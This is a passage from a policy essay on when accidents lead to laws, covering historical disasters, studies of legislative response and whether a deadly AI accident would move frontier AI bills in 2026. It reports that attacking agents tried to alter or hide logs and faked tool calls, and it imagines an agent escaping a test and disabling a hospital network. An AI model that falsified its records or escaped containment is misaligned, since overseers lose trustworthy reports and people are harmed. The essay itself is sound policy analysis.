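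The death toll may still matter when accidents are otherwise alike. A shooting that kills ten people gets more attention than one that kills four, and the politics of guns are the same in both cases. But an oil spill and a plane crash differ in too many other ways for the number of deaths to predict which one Congress will act on.

### Attributable harm

People could trace the harm to a particular product, company or person in ten of the thirteen cases, and six of those ten led to a substantial law. None of the three cases with disputed or untraceable harm led to one. This is roughly what one would expect if legislators need victims who can testify and somebody to blame.

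Visible, traceable harm is not enough to produce a law. The harm from Deepwater Horizon was as visible and traceable as any in the table, but Congress did not tighten the law on drilling. Traceable harm is not strictly necessary either. Congress created the Superfund programme after Love Canal, although nobody had proved that the waste there posed a significant risk.

Tracing the harm to somebody powerful can even make a law harder to pass. The families of the Potomac victims could identify the helicopter that had been flying too high, but it belonged to the United States Army.

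### A prepared bill

Six of the accidents happened when a bill on the subject was already before Congress, and four of those led to a substantial law. Only two of the other seven did, Colonial Pipeline and the school deepfakes. The pattern looks slightly stronger without the driverless-car bill, since a death was unlikely to help a bill that loosened the rules.

Equifax is the worst fit for the idea that an accident produces a law when a bill is already waiting. Congress had been considering data breach bills for at least eight years before the breach, but afterward it passed a free credit freeze instead. A bill that has been pending for years may be well drafted, but it may also still be pending because its opponents are strong. How far a bill has advanced seems to matter more than its age. Both chambers had passed the rail bill before the Chatsworth collision, while the data breach bills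 had never come close to that.

### A change in the blocker's position

This explanation is the hardest to test because it can easily become circular. If a bill passes, its supporters must have overcome whoever was blocking it, so anyone can say afterwards that the accident changed the blocker's position. Avoiding this requires evidence other than the vote itself.

In some cases, there is evidence that the event weakened a law's opponents or changed their position. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House dropped its long-standing support for preemption. The Nvidia scandal was not an accident, but it damaged the company that had defeated the chip bill a year earlier. By contrast, the Hugging Face attack did little harm to the politicians who were blocking the frontier AI bills.

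The elixir case does not fit this pattern. The deaths did not change the mind of Clarence Lea, the committee chair. The bill's supporters conceded instead, as Estes Kefauver did after thalidomide. An accident can end a deadlock by pressuring a law's supporters, if they would rather have a weak law than be blamed for having none.

### An agency that could act instead

Congress has less reason to legislate when an agency already has the power to fix the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered most of the changes after Three Mile Island, the Interior Department rewrote the drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon, and California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks of a crash. Congress did legislate after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 and the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, when no agency had the power to order safety tests for new drugs or set up a billion-dollar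 oil spill fund.

Colonial Pipeline is an exception to the pattern. Twenty days after the company discovered the hack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report attacks. Congress still passed a reporting law, partly because the agency's orders covered only some industries and Congress wanted reports from critical infrastructure generally.

The lack of a suitable agency does not guarantee a law either. For example, no federal agency could routinely inspect the security of credit bureaus, and none has general authority over frontier AI models. An agency may also have the power to act and decline to use it. Railroad regulators set standards for train control in 2005 but did not require anyone to install it, which left Congress to impose that requirement.

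Of the five explanations, whether a bill was already prepared best separates the accidents that produced laws from those that did not, but with only thirteen cases, this result could easily be due to chance. None of the five includes the cost of a law, which helps explain why Congress required free credit freezes and the removal of deepfakes but did not pass a general privacy law.

### Why famous accidents mislead

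Four of the five accidents before 2009 led to a substantial law, compared with two of the eight since. Congress may well have become worse at passing laws, but some of the difference probably comes from which accidents people write about. Histories tend to leave out old accidents that changed nothing, while the news covers recent ones whether or not anything comes of them. The latest accidents have also had less time to lead to laws.

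Selection bias can make an explanation look much better than it is. Suppose grieving families campaign for a law after each of a hundred accidents, and ten of the campaigns succeed. Someone who studies only those ten will find a family campaign in every case and conclude that such campaigns get laws passed, although ninety of the hundred failed.

The Argo Merchant, the Amoco Cadiz and Ixtoc I all spilled oil while the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act was before Congress, but none of them got it passed. If the table included these three spills, the success rate for accidents with a prepared bill would fall from four in six to four in nine.

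Matejova argues in *Silver Linings* that major oil spills can expose failing institutions and give governments an opening to build better ones. The article's three examples, including the Exxon Valdez, are among the most influential spills in recent history. Cases chosen for their influence are useful for studying how a disaster can change policy, but not for estimating how often disasters do.

### More bills, and laws in both directions

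A better method is to count every event of a certain kind, whether or not a law followed. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, did this for American mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, were unrelated to gangs or other crime, and included at least three victims who were not the killer's relatives or partners. They collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states and compared states that had just had a shooting with states that had not.

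A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by about 2.3 percent. Mass shootings cause well under 1 percent of gun deaths, so legislators reacted far more strongly to them than to ordinary murders. By a rough estimate, it would take about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides to produce as many new bills as one death in a mass shooting.

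The results for laws depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, possibly by chance |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, possibly by chance |
| Laws that loosened gun rules | 115% more | No clear change |
| Laws that tightened gun rules | No clear change | No clear change |

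After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, many Americans called for stricter gun laws. The next year Florida's Republican legislature passed a law letting teachers carry guns in school. The law's supporters believed that armed teachers would save lives, so they saw it as a response to the shooting.

The figures on loosening and tightening are less reliable than the figures on bills. Pairs of readers classified each law from a short summary and disagreed about nearly half of them, so Luca and colleagues could use only 37 percent of the laws in this analysis. The estimates for stricter laws were also imprecise, so the study could have missed a real effect. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to stricter laws under both parties, but that result is based on only 11 cases.

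Poliquin, writing about the research after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, noted that most Americans told pollsters they wanted to ban assault weapons. None of the 30 states with a Republican legislature had such a ban. A shooting did not give the national majority any more power in those states.

The most useful finding for new technologies is that a rush of bills after an accident is weak evidence that any of them will pass. Those that do pass may do the opposite of what the victims wanted. This second point may apply less to a new technology, because the two parties have been arguing about guns for decades and may not yet have settled views on, say, AI agents. The method also compares states with one another, so it cannot detect a reaction that happens in every state at once. It could therefore miss part of the reaction to a serious AI accident, which would probably be national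 news on the first day.

### How members of Congress vote after a disaster

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, a 2007 study by the environmental economist Matthew Kahn, covers Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez, the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, and the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Kahn looked at 380 votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had judged important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of the disasters and concerned the same problem.

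Kahn compared how each representative voted on those fifteen bills, which dealt with the subject of the disaster, and on unrelated environmental bills in the same year. Representatives were about 5 percentage points less likely to vote the way the environmental group wanted on the disaster-related bills.

Kahn attributes the drop in support to the bills themselves. He argues that committed environmentalists take the opportunity after a disaster to propose more ambitious bills, which lose the moderates. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress," he said in a university press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). The sponsors of post-disaster bills had voted with the League 73 percent of the time over their careers, compared with 57 percent for the sponsors of other bills. Once Kahn accounted for the sponsor's record,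 the drop in support nearly disappeared.

Members of Congress were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on bills about Love Canal, but 27 points less likely to on bills about Chernobyl. Support also fell on bills about the Exxon Valdez, but Congress still passed the Oil Pollution Act, so a drop in average support does not mean a law will fail. If members would normally support a bill by three to one, its sponsors can demand much more, lose some votes and still pass it.

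The House voted on similar proposals about nuclear liability before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1975 it rejected a proposal to remove the limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, and in 1987 it voted on raising the limit. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 had switched to the industry's side and only five had switched away from it. Members may have changed their minds for other reasons over those twelve years, but if disasters frightened legislators into supporting tougher laws, one would expect more of them to switch away from the industry's side than toward it.

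The League's list probably makes Congress look less responsive than it was, because it usually leaves out nearly unanimous votes. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training nuclear inspectors, and the League did not count that vote. If accidents mostly lead to modest measures that everyone supports, Kahn's method would miss many of those measures.

Congress's attention to Three Mile Island did not last long. The accident came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988. That helps explain why it is useful to have a bill ready when an accident happens.

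Kahn's results suggest that supporters of a new technology law could lose votes by asking for too much after an accident. Even so, a more ambitious bill may be worth a narrower majority. All five disasters involved industries that legislators had known for years. An accident with an unfamiliar technology might teach them something new, which another oil spill would not.

### Whether governments learn from disasters

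A government can pass a law that doesn't fix the problem, or fix it by other means. Researchers who study natural disasters have tried to measure more directly whether problems get fixed.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries that had signed up to a United Nations plan for reducing the damage from floods, storms and other hazards. Each government rated its own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers checked whether countries with more or worse disasters between 2007 and 2011 improved their ratings more over the next four years. They measured each country's disasters against its own past, so a normal year of typhoons in the Philippines would not count as a shock.

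About three quarters of the countries reported some progress, but those with worse disasters improved no more than the others, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or money lost. Australia had nearly three times its usual number of disaster deaths and Canada had fewer than half its usual number, yet neither country's policies changed much. Chile and Japan both had unusually bad disasters, but Chile then reported large improvements and Japan almost none.

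Governments graded themselves in this study, and they have reason to be generous. A country that has just had a terrible flood might instead grade itself more harshly because it has discovered how bad its warnings were, which would hide real improvements. Floods also have no manufacturer to sue or regulate, so the result provides little evidence about laws on products. It does count against the idea that enough suffering will eventually force any government to act.

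In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes to learn when governments learn from disasters and when they merely react. He found that awareness led to new policy when the media covered the event, a large part of the public cared about it, organised groups were pushing for change, and somebody already had policy ideas to offer. The groups and the ideas have to be in place before the disaster.

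Birkland has since become more doubtful of his earlier expectation that a disaster would bring the real problem into focus and narrow the debate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress dealt with how the hijackers had got weapons past security and entered unlocked cockpits, but people also revived a wide range of older proposals, from better bomb detectors to checks on airport staff. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not prove that anybody learned anything, because many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programmes.

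Birkland's conditions fit the cases in the table fairly well. But he studied kinds of disaster that governments had seen many times before and that already had dedicated agencies and experts. A new technology may have no such experts yet, or most of them may work for the companies that make it.

### Whether accidents produce bad laws

A law passed after an accident may be a bad one. Legislators may write it too quickly, design it to prevent the last failure rather than future ones, or leave the details to whoever had a draft ready.

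The best example of haste is the response to 11 September. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks and created the Department of Homeland Security the following year, but the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004, so lawmakers could not have used its findings in either case. Chatsworth is a milder example. After the crash, Congress set an earlier deadline for train control than the Senate's, and the railroads finished the work five years late.

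Most of the laws in the table were less rushed, though. Only Chatsworth and thalidomide led to a law in less than eight months, and Congress had already been working on both bills for over a year. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill and after 15 years of argument.

There is some evidence that governments prepare for the kind of disaster they have just had. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* that more frequent disasters led cities to take fewer measures against other kinds of hazard. But in countries that were better able to adapt, costly disasters led cities to improve their general preparedness as well as their defences against the same hazard.

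Superfund may have been an expensive overreaction. By 2000 the government had spent about $30 billion on roughly 1,500 waste sites. Kahn cites research that found no increase in the price of nearby homes after a cleanup. If the waste had been a serious danger and the cleanup had removed it, people should have been willing to pay more to live there. But Kahn points out that buyers may not have trusted the government to have done the job.

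Drafts prepared before an accident are a problem when the accident has little to do with them, as when thalidomide's harm to babies helped pass a rule that companies must prove their medicines work. But a prepared draft is also the best protection against haste, because opponents have had time to find its mistakes and its drafters have had time to correct them. It is therefore rarely fair to criticize the same provision both for being written in a panic and for having been drafted years earlier.

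None of these studies compares laws passed after accidents with laws passed in calmer times, so they can't show that accidents make laws worse. Laws passed in calmer times can be bad too, because an industry often has the most influence when nobody else is paying attention. Kahn left the question open in 2007, suggesting that public anger might lead Congress to pass wasteful rules or might help a scattered public win useful ones against well-organised polluters.

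### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Instead of legislating after an accident, governments can wait for good evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting has its own drawbacks, especially when the companies that would be regulated control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Governments may therefore be waiting for evidence that no one is required to give them.

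They also warn against treating a good record as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to ignore warnings.

They argue that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says it is too early to act, but not to assume the company is wrong. By the mid-1960s doctors had strong evidence that smoking killed people, so there was much less left to learn by waiting than there is with AI disasters that have not happened.

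Casper and colleagues make the fairly modest recommendation that governments begin with rules that help them find and study the risks of AI, and they list 15 goals for such rules. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could reasonably agree on this, since a company that reports its failures will provide evidence for whichever side is right. The argument is a much weaker defence of expensive restrictions, where a mistake would do more harm.

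Waiting for an accident may not improve the evidence. The deaths at Chatsworth hardly changed the regulators' calculation that train control would cost more than it saved, but they made that calculation much harder for a member of Congress to defend.

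## Whether an AI accident with clear victims would unlock frontier AI bills

People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe often expect a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", to come first and persuade governments to act, much as the Chatsworth crash pushed Congress to require train control by an earlier deadline. In September 2026, ten House members used the phrase for that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Congress passed nothing after those incidents, but nobody had died in them, so they don't show what Congress would do if an AI system killed people whose names and faces were on the news.

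### The case for expecting a response

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the prediction that a limited disaster would lead to global cooperation on safety. People have since disagreed about what counts as such a warning shot. A strict definition requires the event to change the minds of more than half of the people who had dismissed the danger, which hardly any disaster does. Under a looser definition, a series of frightening failures could count if it gradually won people over.

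The basic argument is that a busy legislator can ignore the risk of human extinction because it sounds like science fiction, but would find it much harder to ignore a constituent whose mother has just died.

The usual precedent is the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Fallout crossed Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. Neither treaty required safer reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the treaties quickly because it already had the Soviet Union as a member and experts whom both sides trusted.

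Other disasters had less effect on international law. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and produced no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. After Covid-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. But by then DuPont, a major manufacturer of the chemicals, had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing a treaty.

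Governments agreed fastest when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, and they already had a remedy and an institution they trusted. American law shows a similar pattern, although both patterns rest on a few famous cases. AI has no institution equivalent to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Why people might learn the wrong lesson

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want a halt to frontier AI development, doubt that a disaster would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. The disaster would come from a weaker system, so people could easily blame something other than the danger the two warn about.

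If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people using AI, and that the companies must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, they could say that the trick would not have worked on a smarter model. Soares and Yudkowsky note that Covid-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though nobody could rule out a lab leak.

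The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock that did lead to drastic action. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and they used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who were ready to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI accident in the same way. The precedent is awkward for anyone who wants good laws, because the attacks were not evidence for the policy.

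People may also have to understand a danger before they can recognise a warning about it. If AI caused deaths at several hospitals, one hospital might first blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

The events of September 2026 partly support this. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for the Senate's bipartisan bill. It cannot have been the original motive, because John Thune said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times. But Coxon explained what the summer's incidents might mean, and many members of Congress seem to have needed that explanation.

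People needed no theory to see that Elixir Sulfanilamide had to come off the shelves after it killed patients. Deaths caused by AI might make the need for action just as obvious. But they would most clearly support a law to prevent that kind of death, and the frontier bills are mostly about much larger disasters that have not happened.

### A model in which disasters do not slow the race

Tan's paper makes a more surprising claim, that a warning shot would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. It models two countries, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The model uses five quantities:

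- **V** is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- **π** is the probability that it is safe.
- **D** is the cost of a catastrophe to each country.
- **I** is the cost of deploying.
- **S** is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe does the same damage to both countries, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D.

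Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each country 100. If AGI is worth 60, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower expects −50. A country would therefore deploy at an expected loss because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. It would deploy if AGI was worth more than 20, but deployment would have a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region".

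If a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the second number rises from 120 to 220, but the first stays at 20, so neither country slows down. The race may even speed up if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. For example, if each thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 percent chance, the warning shot lowers the value at which it deploys from 10 to zero.

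The result depends on some strong assumptions, most importantly that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway. If both waited in the example, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan discusses a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which the countries choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of going first, so a frightening accident could make a difference. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. The two models differ in whether they assume the countries can still stop together, and algebra can't show which assumption is right.

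The model also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. If the second country could expect 30 percent of the benefits, the value at which a country deploys would rise from 20 to 50. Nobody knows how large the advantage of coming first would really be.

Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes only people's estimate of D. But an accident might also convince them that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would lower π. If π fell from 50 to 25 percent, the threshold would double from 20 to 40. So even in Tan's model, an accident that lowered π could slow the race a little.

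Tan allows one large exception: a disaster could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require developers to deposit money before deploying, and could keep the deposit of any developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. In the original example, a deposit of 200 would raise the threshold from 20 to 220, where deployment becomes worthwhile for both countries together. Tan admits no one could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

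The model explains why an accident might fail to persuade some members of Congress, but it doesn't predict that Congress would ignore one. A senator who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world can be horrified by deaths at an American hospital and still vote against anything that might let China build it first.

### Twelve deaths at a hospital

One of Tan's examples of a warning shot is an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. In a simpler hypothetical case, an AI agent disables a hospital's computer network overnight in March 2027. Nurses lose the drug records and some patient monitor alarms, and twelve patients die before staff restore the system. Logs show that the agent ran on a model from one of the largest AI developers.

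The logs would identify the developer, but they would not settle who was at fault. That would depend on how the agent got into the network:

| What happened | Whom people would blame | How they might defend themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped from the developer's own test | The developer | Nobody could have foreseen it, and the hospital had no backup |
| A contractor installed the agent to maintain the network | The contractor and the hospital | The model ignored its instructions |
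| A criminal used the agent to extort money | The criminal, then the hospital | The developer's safeguards were too weak |

The first version would be worst for the developer, because no customer or criminal would share the blame. The second seems more likely to produce a long argument. The developer would say that the contractor gave the agent too much access, and the contractor would blame an employee's badly worded instruction. After Elaine Herzberg's death, prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat, although investigators also found serious failings at Uber.

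The developer could also dispute the number of deaths, since some of the twelve might have been in intensive care and already close to death. This would probably be a weaker defence than OpenAI's in the Raine case, because a hospital can usually show when an alarm stopped working.

None of the pending bills fits all three versions:

- **The FRONTIER Act** has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which this accident would not reach unless many other patients were badly hurt. As with Hugging Face, the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend the model over this accident alone.
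- **The AI Kill Switch Act** could protect the next hospital, through a shutdown order, but not this one.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act** would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They suit an agent that broke in from outside, but they may not cover one that the hospital had let in.
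- **The Stop Rogue AI Act** would produce standards for organisations that use agents, so it best suits the contractor's mistake.

The Senate negotiators' draft might come closest. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described its duty of care in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That duty would put the developer's conduct at issue regardless of how the agent reached the hospital. But the negotiators had not published a bill, and because their draft was about catastrophic risks, it might have its own threshold.

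The mismatch would not necessarily stop a bill from passing. Thalidomide, a safety disaster, helped pass a rule requiring companies to prove that their medicines work. But opponents could easily object if the Act's definition of a catastrophe excluded the accident its supporters kept citing. They could also offer Congress a less demanding law, such as one requiring hospitals to keep backups.

### Whose votes would have to change

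The election has already removed some of the people who blocked the 2026 bills. In September, Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write rules for AI, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reported. From January 2027 he will no longer decide what the House votes on, and it did not take another accident after Hugging Face to change his mind.

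Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes, they will need:

| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

It is optimistic to assume that every Democrat would vote for the bill. In 2010 two Democratic senators opposed unlimited liability for oil companies after Deepwater Horizon, and two similar defections would raise the number of Republicans needed to end debate from four to six. Democrats might also split over preemption. If four Republicans would vote only for a law that overrode California's, some Democrats would probably oppose it.

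Finding four Republican senators to support a frontier AI bill is plausible even without an accident. Ted Cruz, John Thune, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy all worked on AI safety legislation in 2026, although not on the same bill. Cruz says in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. An accident that killed twelve people could make it harder for these senators to abandon negotiations.

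A veto-proof majority would be much harder to find. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which members of both parties launched on 19 November, has eight Republicans. If all eight return in January and vote for the bill, its supporters could still be 23 votes short of an override in the House.

President Trump's position therefore matters more than any senator's. In September he warned that restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. After the hospital deaths he could hardly call the danger a hoax again, but he could blame the hospital. He could also have the Commerce Department take the model offline, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. That would protect patients and make a new law seem less urgent.

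He might also sign a narrow bill. He has said he favours kill switches, and he could accept a requirement for one and a duty to report accidents, but reject audits or a duty of care. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March. As AP describes it, the framework covers matters such as children, electricity prices and censorship, so a hospital accident would do little to help supporters of a frontier law align their bill with it.

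### What people could prepare beforehand

On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum rules that states could exceed. The letter summarizes the groups' demands well, but negotiators would need agreed legal text, as they already had for the rail bill before Chatsworth.

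Some of that drafting could begin with small accidents. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could decide now what should happen after an accident that kills twelve people, before a particular company is facing blame and lobbying over the wording. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, won a House seat in November and will soon bring that experience to Congress.

They could also settle who will be in charge. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, but Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a similar panel there to protect their jurisdictions. A dispute like that can take up months after an accident, as the one over the ROTOR and ALERT Acts did.

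Incident reporting would help in a different way, because Congress cannot respond to accidents it doesn't hear about. According to Crowell & Moring, a framework by Maria Cantwell would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and losses of control over AI agents. Reports of near misses could also show that the hospital deaths were not a freak event.

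The hospital example assumed that the logs were accurate, which might be too optimistic. Researchers who studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face found that some had looked for ways to alter or hide records of their actions. MeriTalk reports that agents had successfully faked "tool calls", their requests to use other software, in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The researchers described the faking as small in scale, but investigators would still want records that the agent could not edit.

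They would also need to work independently and fairly fast. OpenAI's outside reviewers published their analysis of Hugging Face within six weeks, but OpenAI had asked them to do it. The National Transportation Safety Board was independent, but it took 20 months to investigate Herzberg's death, and the driverless-car bill had expired by then. A permanent board for AI accidents could publish the basic facts in the first weeks and its full explanation later, though that explanation might never be as complete as one for a plane crash. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that NASA's engineers could work out what probably caused the Apollo 1 fire because they understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas nobody can trace an AI's behaviour that precisely.

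The new caucus plans to fill part of this gap by bringing together AI developers, technical experts and government officials when a serious incident occurs, to brief members and identify possible responses (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Smalley thought its Republican membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

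A quick briefing could stop members from settling on a wrong explanation in the first few days. But a caucus has no power to demand documents or send a bill to the floor, and the developer whose agent disabled the hospital might know much more than anyone else at the briefing. Without independent investigators, the caucus could spread the company's account faster.

### The objection to hoping for a disaster

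Some campaigners have said openly that they hope for a warning shot, an AI accident serious enough to prompt legislation. Others who share their fears find this callous, because the point of AI safety is to prevent the deaths such an accident would cause. The hope is also insulting to the public, since it assumes that people cannot understand a danger until it kills some of them.

A further practical objection is that people who expect a disaster to settle the argument have less reason to do the slow work of persuading others beforehand. Without that work, the disaster may change very little.

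A legislator can draft a bill for the day after an accident without wanting one, and can try to pass it before one happens. When the caucus launched, Don Beyer, one of its chairs, said that "we can't afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt frontier AI development, isn't waiting for one either. At the start of December it began a campaign costing at least $1 million, which AP says it based on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.
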